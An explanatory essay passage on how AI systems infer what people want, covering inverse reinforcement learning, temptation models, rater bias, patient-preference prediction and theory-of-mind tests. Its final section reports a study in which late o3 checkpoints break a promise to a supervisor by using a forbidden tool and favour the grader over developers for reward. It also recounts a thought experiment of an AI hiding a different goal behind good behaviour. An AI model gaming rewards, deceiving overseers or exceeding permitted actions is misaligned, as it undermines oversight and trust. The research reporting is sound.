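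Economists accept the assumption because it lets them predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied little, so economists had few past changes to learn from. They inferred what car owners wanted and calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution. IRL has also had commercial success. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

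### The doughnut shop

Random errors do limited harm, because someone who prefers tea will still choose it more often over enough mornings. Systematic errors don't cancel out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats all errors as random will predict this person's behaviour very well but infer that they want to smoke.

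Evans and colleagues built an alternative around hyperbolic discounting, a standard psychological model of temptation. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay, here in days. Someone who discounts this way would take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. But they would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the 100.

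Their main example is Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the café is two steps beyond the shop, and that doughnuts are enjoyable at first but unpleasant afterwards:

| | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 6 | 3 |
| Reward one step later | −4 | 3 |
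| Total without discounting | 2 | 6 |
| Discounted value four steps before the shop | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Discounted value at the shop door | 4 | 1.75 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out, but prefers doughnuts when she reaches the door of the doughnut shop. If she ends up eating doughnuts nine days out of ten, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a β of 1 will infer that doughnuts are worth 2.2 more to her than the café, when the café is actually worth 4 more. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, and an AI that acted on that answer might start delivering doughnuts to her even though she values the café more.

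The algorithm of Evans and colleagues considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how random their choices are, how steeply they discount future rewards, and whether they anticipate temptation. It then works out which of them would probably have taken Alice's route. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so if Alice had simply wanted a doughnut, she would probably have gone there. Unless her choices are very random, the most likely explanation is that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she passes the shop. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer without a model of temptation would have to treat Beth's detour as a mistake.

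The evidence that people reason this way is mixed. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen signs that the person preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnuts. Other participants, who had not seen those signs, more often wrote that the person had not known about the nearer shop or liked the further one better. In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at a doughnut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour. The algorithm calculated a 59% chance that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. But if people simply counted visits, nearly all of them should have said doughnuts.

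The algorithm also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted totals as what Alice really wants and her change of mind at the door as a bias. Someone could reply that at the door she really does want a doughnut, and that her earlier plan was the mistake. Many people would accept the algorithm's assumption about smoking, but perhaps fewer would accept it about an occasional doughnut.

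Even an observer with the right model of temptation may not learn enough from people's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally contains too little information to work out which policy is best for them.

### Learning the bias from data

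Temptation is one of many biases, and programming them all by hand would take a long time. An algorithm could instead learn from data how people err. But if it learns their errors and their preferences together from the same behaviour, then by Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem it cannot tell a strange preference from a strange bias.

Researchers could learn what mistakes people make separately from what they want, by watching them play a game with a known score and then assuming they make the same mistakes elsewhere. They would no longer have to assume a particular bias, but they would have to assume that the players wanted a high score and that people err in the same way outside the game. The first assumption fails if someone crashes a car in a video game to see what happens, and the second fails if a careful driver takes risks only on screen.

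Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in their review *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also doubt that any planner, learned or hand-built, will be free of errors, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

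### How much harm a small error can do

If every planner is slightly wrong, it matters whether a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate study this sensitivity by measuring the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means both rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

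Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed number γ. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's value for γ is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

To see why, suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way. Stopping gives them a reward of *x* when they reach the shop and *y* when they get home from it, so it is worth *x* + γ*y*. Their choices show that stopping is worth 1. In truth they enjoy the shop, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 could infer instead that *x* is 91 and *y* is −100, because

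$$91 - 0.9 \times 100 = 1.$$

But if the person's γ is really 0.95, the same rewards make stopping worth 91 − 95 = −4. An AI that used this reward function with the correct γ would keep them away from a shop they like. If the observer's γ were closer to 0.95, larger values of *x* and *y* would have the same effect.

Being slightly wrong about the consequences of an action can be just as harmful. Say someone's choices show that taking the bus is worth 1 more than walking, and the observer thinks the bus is late half the time. The observer could infer that a punctual bus is worth −9 and a late one 11, relative to walking, which average to 1. If the bus is actually late only 40% of the time, those values make taking it worth −1, and an AI using them would tell the person to walk.

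These results hold under fairly mild conditions. The result about discounting requires that actions make some difference to what happens next, and that the person behaves the same when reward is shifted between earlier and later steps, with the right adjustment for delay. The result about consequences requires that only an action's average reward affects behaviour, not how that reward is divided among possible outcomes. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational planners meet these conditions.

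Both proofs also let the observer choose any reward function that fits the behaviour. A single bad case counts against a planner, even if it relies on rewards few people would believe, such as a shopper gaining 91 from reaching a shop and losing 100 on getting home. An algorithm that favoured small rewards would have found the right answer in that example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, but the limits would have to be loose enough to include the true reward function. Their theorems show that IRL cannot guarantee a good answer without further assumptions, but they do not show that it usually gives a bad one.

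A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. With a β of 1, someone who takes tea 50.25% of the time prefers it by 0.01, while someone who takes it 49.75% of the time prefers coffee by the same amount, so misreading a few choices would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any planner in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, provided that the possible reward functions include all those of some given size. But their scale measures only the order of preferences, so a mistake about someone who barely cares counts as much as any other, even though this tea drinker would hardly notice being given coffee.

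Experiments suggest that improving the planner can be worthwhile even if nobody can make it perfect. Skalse and Abate's review describes tests in *Human irrationality* (Chan and colleagues, 2021) that included many biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong planners led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate planners reduced these errors.

### Assuming less

Several papers from 2026 try to replace unrealistic assumptions about people with weaker or more plausible ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who do not yet know what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before learning that they like thrillers most. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would treat the viewer's early choices as informed ones.

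What an observer can learn depends on how the viewer improves. Suppose the observer assumes only that the viewer eventually does about as well, on average, as if they had watched their favourite genre all along. The observer can then guess that the favourite is whichever genre the viewer watched last, and this guess will be right more and more often. But the observer may not learn the viewer's other preferences, because someone who watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally.

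If the observer instead assumes that the viewer is Boltzmann rational about their current opinions, and that those opinions approach the truth, the observer can infer how much the viewer likes every genre by counting the films they watch in each. When the viewer learns quickly enough, observing a hundred times as many films reduces the average error roughly tenfold. This method requires the observer to know β and the viewer to keep watching some films of every genre. If the viewer gave up on westerns after one bad film, neither they nor the observer might ever discover that the viewer likes them.

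*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the observer knows the most each person could be losing by choosing imperfectly, and makes no assumption about why they do so. If a driver always uses the coast road and loses at most 0.1 by doing so, the observer can rule out every reward function on which another road is more than 0.1 better. Observing another driver with different habits may rule out more, and the observer keeps only the reward functions consistent with every driver.

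Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied group can reveal which reward functions make the best policy optimal, even if nobody in the group comes close to following it. They also construct cases in which methods based on Boltzmann-style choice or on ranking people by skill remain wrong by a fixed amount, while theirs gets as close to the truth as desired. However, the observer must set a limit on how much each driver could be losing, and this is difficult. A limit that is too low can exclude what the driver wants, and setting it correctly requires some idea of what would be best for the driver, which is much of what the observer was trying to learn. Observing more drivers also can't rule out a reward function that values everything equally, so the observer needs another rule to exclude it.

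People also plan only so far ahead, and how far depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assumed that a person has the same reward function throughout but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They tested this on 52 people playing a game about crossing a road and 47 playing one about overtaking on a motorway. Letting foresight vary raised the share of actions the algorithm predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in the first game and from 63% to 72% in the second.

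The inferred reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had found, so most of the considerable improvement in prediction probably came from a better account of how people plan, rather than of what they want. The estimates of players' foresight also correlated with the players' own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which suggests that they measure something real about the players.

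### Training on comparisons

Developers of language models use a similar assumption when they train on human comparisons. A person called a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They usually adjust it so that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B is close to

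$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

The method assumes that raters' choices reflect what they want, apart from random slips. Suppose raters have one minute for each pair, too short to check facts, and they pick the more confident answer 73% of the time whether or not it is correct. The reward model will learn to score the more confident answer one point higher. Hiring more raters would not help if they were all equally rushed, just as watching Alice for longer would not reveal that she prefers the café.

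Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues point out that raters are also imperfect in different ways, so they cannot stand in for a single ideal expert. If half the raters choose the shorter of two answers 95% of the time, and the other half choose the longer one 60% of the time, together they choose the shorter answer 67.5% of the time. A reward model with one score per answer will then learn a mild preference for brevity, which neither group has. The raters may also want different things than the people who will eventually use the model.

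Giving raters more time and a way to look things up would probably make their choices more accurate. Developers would then be assuming that a rater's considered judgment is closer to what the rater wants than a quick one. That assumption is reasonable for questions of fact, but less obvious for a joke or a message of sympathy, where the first reaction may be the better guide.

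## How well do current AI models infer what people want?

AI models predict patients' treatment choices about as well as relatives do, but relatives are wrong about a third of the time. Medicine is a useful place to test this skill because doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would want. Researchers can measure the accuracy of these predictions by comparing them with the answers of people who can still speak for themselves.

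### How well relatives do

A surrogate makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask the patient whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 such studies, which included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. For dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

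Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand made no difference. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

Relatives also tend to be overconfident. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose live-in partners also took the survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well. Yet 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner, and 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. Still, on three questions about medical treatment, people who said they knew their partner's wishes very well got about half a question more right than people who said they didn't.

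### What a simple rule would score

Accuracy can be misleading when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the patients' answers. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met any of them could have scored 97.5% by always predicting that the patient wanted it.

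A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is how often the surrogates were right, and $p_e$ is how often they would have been right if they had handed out the same number of yeses at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. The surrogates also said yes 195 times, so $p_e$ is $0.975^2 + 0.025^2$, or 0.9513, and kappa is only 0.18. That was the highest kappa of the four scenarios, even though the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall.

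The Swiss couples had the same problem. In the survey, 94.6% of people said they would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain the ability to make decisions, but only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where it applied, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On such questions, knowing the patient was no more useful than knowing what most Americans want, so a machine that matches relatives' accuracy may have learned nothing about the individual.

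### Predictions by machine

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained conventional machine-learning models, not language models, on 1,811 people from the same Swiss survey. One model used only demographic data, another used facts likely to be in a medical record, and a third also used personal preferences. The models predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, and all three did better than the people's partners.

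In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so always predicting yes would score about 63%. The best model beat that by only about seven points. Its advantage over partners may also depend on how one counts partners who answered that they had no idea. A doctor might reasonably prefer a relative who admits not knowing to a model that always gives an answer.

Language models can work from examples of a person's choices without a separate training run. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 questions about pairs of cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing a patient's answers to five questions, GPT-4 predicted the answers to 20 new ones with 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 64%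 with ten sample answers and 70.5% with 28.

However, the 50 patients were synthetic, and Cheng and colleagues generated their answers from those of real people with a history of cancer. They described GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogates attempted these questions, so the two figures come from different tests.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up from May 2026, tested how well GPT-4 could predict choices between donor kidneys made by 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences. GPT-4 was 75.5% accurate when given one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% accurate when given five. The small improvement suggests that much of its success came from predicting what most patients would choose.

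The simulated patients are also easier to understand than real ones in one respect, because they have no systematic biases such as giving in to temptation. The statistical model that produced their choices uses the Boltzmann formula, so their only errors are random slips. These slips limit how accurately anyone can predict the choices, since even someone who knew a patient's preferences perfectly could not predict when the patient would slip.

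*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's earlier decisions improved their predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information to predict most of the person's choices.

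| Predictor | Choice it predicted | Whose choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Mostly life-saving treatment | 2,595 patients | 68% |
| Starke and colleagues' best model | Resuscitation | 1,811 Swiss adults | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 answers | Cancer treatment | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, given 5 answers | Which donor kidney to accept | 605 synthetic patients | 80.0% |
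| Small neural network, given 20 answers | Who should get a kidney | Survey respondents | 82.4% |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the questions differ in difficulty. The newest model Cheng and colleagues tested in either study was GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A fair comparison would test a current model, the patients' relatives and a simple rule on the same questions, and score all three against real patients' answers.

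### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their proposal for a more personal kind of predictor, the P4. It would be a language model further trained on one patient's data, such as emails, medical records and social media posts. Earp and colleagues have not finished building one.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that no such model would be worth having. If a patient once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read what she wrote. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model has to rely on patterns in other people's text. It might, for example, have learned to associate refusing life support with liking Chinese takeaways and horror films. Because the model would answer in the patient's own style, her family could mistake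 a guess for her wishes. Training would also remove the context of her writing, such as whether she was joking and who she was writing to.

Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages in the patient's messages and quote them with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would decide what the passages mean.

Earp and colleagues finished their paper before Marchegiani's came out, but they answer similar objections. They treat the danger of falling back on other people's views as a technical problem, and think the only way to find out how serious it is would be to build a P4 and test it. They add that some patients have no relative to ask, and that decades of efforts to get people to write down their wishes have had little success. In one of their examples, a P4 supports its prediction with an email from 1990, in which a man said he would never want to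 be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. This example supports Marchegiani just as well, since a search tool could find the same email.

The dilemma is convincing when one message settles the question, but evidence about what people want is often scattered. A patient may have complained about a week in hospital, admired how a friend coped with paralysis, and given up a risky hobby when her children were born. None of these facts is decisive, though together they might be. A search tool would leave relatives to weigh them, and relatives are not very good at that. It is unclear whether a language model would do better, and there is reason to doubt it because language models made poor use of examples in *Who Gets the Kidney?*.

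Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of a study in which language models answered surveys on behalf of 1,052 people after reading long interviews with them. The models scored about 85%, which Earp and colleagues say would be much better than most surrogates. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, a score of 85% would mean that the models matched them on

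$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$$

of questions, the same as the usual figure for surrogates. Marchegiani adds that these models had the whole interview in front of them, whereas a P4 would have to absorb years of messages during training.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unexpectedly changed their wishes for end-of-life care. A model trained on someone's old messages could therefore predict what they used to want rather than what they want now.

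People also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues think the P4 should sometimes depart from the choice a patient would have made. For example, they think it should recommend a drip for a patient who would have refused one only because of a morbid fear of needles, since the drip fits the patient's deeper values. This is a normative assumption, like treating Alice's visit to the doughnut shop as a lapse. The accuracy scores above do not test it, because they compare predictions with what people said they would choose, even when fear drove the choice.

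One way to avoid both difficulties is to involve patients while they can still answer. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that would learn a patient's priorities by working through scenarios with them. The patient could then correct it.

### Keeping track of what others know

Working out what someone wants often requires knowing what they believe. A man who opens an empty cupboard may want the biscuits he thinks are still there. Psychologists test the ability to infer beliefs by presenting a story in which one person leaves the room and another moves an object, then asking where the first person will look for it.

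According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), early reports found language models competitive with people on such stories, but work by Ullman in 2023 showed that their performance was fragile when the stories changed slightly. If the object had been in a glass jar, for example, the person could see that it was gone, but a model that had only learned the usual answer would still predict that they would look inside. That result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models from 2023 or earlier.

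*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether newer models could identify people's beliefs and also act on them. The paper illustrates the difference with three colleagues, A, B and C, who want the earliest possible meeting and start out believing that everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then tells only A that 14:00 is no longer possible, and C tells only A that 15:00 is no longer possible. Based on what each knows, A should propose 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00. To get B's and C's proposals right, a model that has read the whole story must ignore what each of them hasn't been told.

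The real scheduling test had five people, five meetings and 16 time slots, and some existing appointments could move at a cost. A plan counted as correct only if it was the cheapest one possible given what the person proposing it knew. In a separate test, the models followed people moving objects around a simulated house and then coordinated a shared task there. The belief and plan scores below come from slightly different sets of stories:

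| Model | Calendar beliefs | Best plan | Household beliefs | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 68.9% | 71.2% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.2% | 88.7% | 62.8% | 55.0% |

On the 91 stories that allow a direct comparison, Claude got all 455 beliefs right but only 309 of 455 plans. Planning itself caused some of the mistakes. Even when Yin and colleagues gave Claude the correct beliefs in symbolic form, it chose the best plan only 84% of the time, up from 69%, on the stories they used for this comparison.

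The planning scores are also weaker evidence of understanding other people than they appear to be. Someone who gave every person the best plan for the actual calendars, ignoring what each person knew, would have scored 96%. A person's limited knowledge made a better plan look possible in only 19 cases. Gemini got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got ten each. The sample is small, but taking the other person's point of view mattered most in these cases.

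In the household stories, Claude often assumed that people knew things they didn't. When someone had no idea where an object was, Claude recognised this less than half the time. Its score for household beliefs rose from 71% to 92% when Yin and colleagues told it which locations each person had learned about. Yet it completed 95% of the household tasks without that help, because a task may depend on only one or two of the beliefs.

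Yin and colleagues did not test people on the same stories, so the results don't show whether the models are better or worse than people at this. The stories also state what everyone is trying to achieve, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can work out what someone wants. In the postponed dinner example, the woman knew what her friend believed, and the hard part was working out what her friend wanted.

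### Spotting the ball

Much of what people infer about each other comes from faces, posture and where someone is looking. *Spot the Ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by erasing the ball from 150 photographs of football, basketball and volleyball, then asking people and AI models which of 60 squares in each photograph it had been in. The ball usually covered a little over two squares, so random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

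People located the ball correctly between 19% and 34% of the time, depending on the sport, and no model did better than 17%. In volleyball, the models' guesses were on average about twice as far from the ball as people's. The models seemed to rely on a crude rule, placing the ball close to a player about 90% of the time. People did this 65% to 75% of the time, and the ball was close to a player in 52% of cases. Asking the models to pay attention to gaze and posture did not make them as accurate as people.

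But the models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, LLaMA 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. All four were small or fast models, and stronger ones were available even in November 2025, so these scores are poor evidence of what the best models can do now. Also, the task tests whether someone can tell what players are looking at, which is only a step towards knowing what they want.

### Social understanding in video

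*Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), a study of video, found a much smaller gap. It used 145 one-minute clips of people interacting and 943 multiple-choice questions about their behaviour, intentions and feelings, such as why an audience is laughing. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. People score about 85%. The models received one frame per second and no sound, but half of the runs included a transcript of the speech.

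| Model | Transcript only | Pictures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, with Qwen2-VL 7B for pictures | 64.6% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 79.2% | 82.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest closed model in the study, scored within three points of people when it had a transcript and within six when it had only pictures. The study included none of the models that Yin and colleagues tested.

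Multiple-choice scores may overstate the models' ability, because some wrong answers are implausible regardless of the video. Qwen2 7B got 64.6% without seeing any frames. Mathur and colleagues also asked models to describe, in their own words, what in the video was relevant to a question. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 68% on the multiple-choice questions, but people rated its descriptions 8.9 out of 30 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest rating, 25.9, so its success is less likely to come from having answers to choose from.

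### Are models better with words than with pictures?

We might expect AI to do well when someone has put the social evidence into words and badly when it has to be seen, because so much text is about what people want. *Social Caption* gives this some support, since every model it tested did better with a transcript, by up to 13 points. LongVA, one of the weaker models, did no better with video and a transcript than a text-only model did with the transcript alone, allowing for chance.

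But the difference was only three points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for the two related Qwen models, pictures alone were as useful as words alone. A transcript also adds what people said, which the silent pictures don't contain, so people would probably do better with one too. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that models are bad at understanding what they see.

Models can also fail when the evidence is put into words. Claude misjudged more than a quarter of household beliefs in a text-only test, and language models made little use of people's written decisions about kidneys. At most, these studies support the conclusion that older and smaller models depended heavily on words. Comparing *Spot the Ball* with the written tests would exaggerate the contrast, because the written tests often used newer models and the tasks were different.

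A better test would give one model the same evidence in pictures and in words. Balamurugan and colleagues came close by having models answer questions about the players' positions, postures and gazes before guessing where the ball was. This did not reliably help, and in volleyball it increased LLaMA's average error from 173 pixels to 273. But the models wrote the descriptions themselves, so a model that misread a player's gaze would have based its guess on that mistake. If a person wrote the descriptions instead and the model then found the ball as often as people do, its problem would be seeing where the players were looking. If it still failed, the problem would be working out what their behaviour meant.

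## If an AI can infer human values, what problem remains?

Current AI models are uneven at working out what people want, but they are far better at it than any program was when researchers first worried about machines with the wrong goals. Some of those researchers argued that human values are too complicated to write into a machine. People now disagree about whether language models have solved that problem, and whether it was the problem the researchers had in mind.

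### The genie and the broom

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be further from the building's centre, and a genie throws her out of it. The person hadn't specified that she should be alive and unhurt, among many other things. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares thought the scene was fairly realistic compared with other fictional depictions of AI.

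Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He thought they had expected it to be hard to build a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, since anyone can ask it about an outcome and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that they had expected AI to misunderstand people. An AI could understand human values and still not provide this function, because it might lie or keep quiet. Barnett accepted that getting an AI to care about the function's answers was a separate problem.

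Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values mattered because it meant that more had to go into those preferences, and that it was easier to get wrong. He compared a good predictive model of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but are not the main difficulty.

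Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also doubted that an ordinary person's judgment was a high enough standard. He thought that even people can't say directly what a superintelligence should aim for, though careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by telling it to work out what humanity would want if humanity knew more. He predicted that the next generation of models, if trained only on text up to 1990, would not come up with proposals like that on their own. Rob Bensinger, the third MIRI researcher in the discussion, wrote that MIRI had never considered Barnett's function an important part of the problem. But he admitted that MIRI should have been more explicit about how hard it is to make an AI adopt the goal its designers intended.

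The old texts support both sides. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda warned that it was not enough to build systems smart enough to figure out the intended goals. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say this was their argument all along. But the same passage also calls it implausible, even for simple tasks, to write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine can read. Barnett also found a MIRI page, probably by Yudkowsky, which says that "the whole problem" would probably be solved by having a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value.

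A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people who worried about AI around 2015 expected it to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. Few people would now expect a language model in charge of the broom to flood the room. The restated argument is stronger because it concerns what models do and not only what they can say.

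None of this contradicts Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. GPT-4 learned from text in which people constantly judge what others want, so it could pick up their normative assumptions from those judgements.

### Knowing, caring and extending

The two sides were partly arguing about different problems, because three are easy to confuse: knowing what people want, caring about it, and working out what they would want in situations nobody has faced. A con artist may know exactly what a lonely widow wants and use it to take her savings. A devoted nephew may care about her and keep buying her the wrong presents. And a friend who knows her well and cares about her might have no idea whether she would want an AI that imitates her late husband's voice.

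It is hard to say what it means for a machine to care. For practical purposes, an AI cares about what people want if its actions would change when their wants changed, even if something that usually goes with those wants, such as what earns a high score in training, stayed the same.

A defender of MIRI's position argued under Barnett's post that this is harder to achieve than knowledge because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry too, so training on almost any subject tends to correct the bad reasoning. But an AI can be indifferent to people without being any worse at chemistry. Another commenter objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training. The defender replied that an AI whose real goal is to calculate digits of pi could learn that behaving well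 serves this goal, and training would then reward it exactly as much as an AI with the intended goal.

### When the grader wants something else

That last argument was only a thought experiment in 2023, but researchers have since tested something close to it. In reinforcement learning, a usually automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues high scores acts just like one that does what they intended.

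Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. They used training because a model given these claims in its instructions might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

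They then compared how often the two copies behaved in a certain way, *f*:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is the rate of *f* when the grader *G* wants it and the developers *D* want the opposite, and the second is the rate when those preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the developers'. The test needs this conflict because, if the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing and gone along with it for their sake.

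Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The earliest and latest versions broke the promise at these rates:

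| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had been breaking the promise almost as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted completed tasks changed little. It nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader wanted honesty.

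A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, later versions of the model were more likely to choose the style that the documents said the grader preferred, whether that conflicted with what users wanted, what leadership wanted or what invented EU laws required. When the documents described a conflict only between users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the training run.

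In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 recalls that leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs tests, and it goes on to make the promise and break it. This is a fairly direct case of knowing without caring. But the researchers had supplied the information about leadership, so the experiment doesn't show whether o3 could have inferred it.

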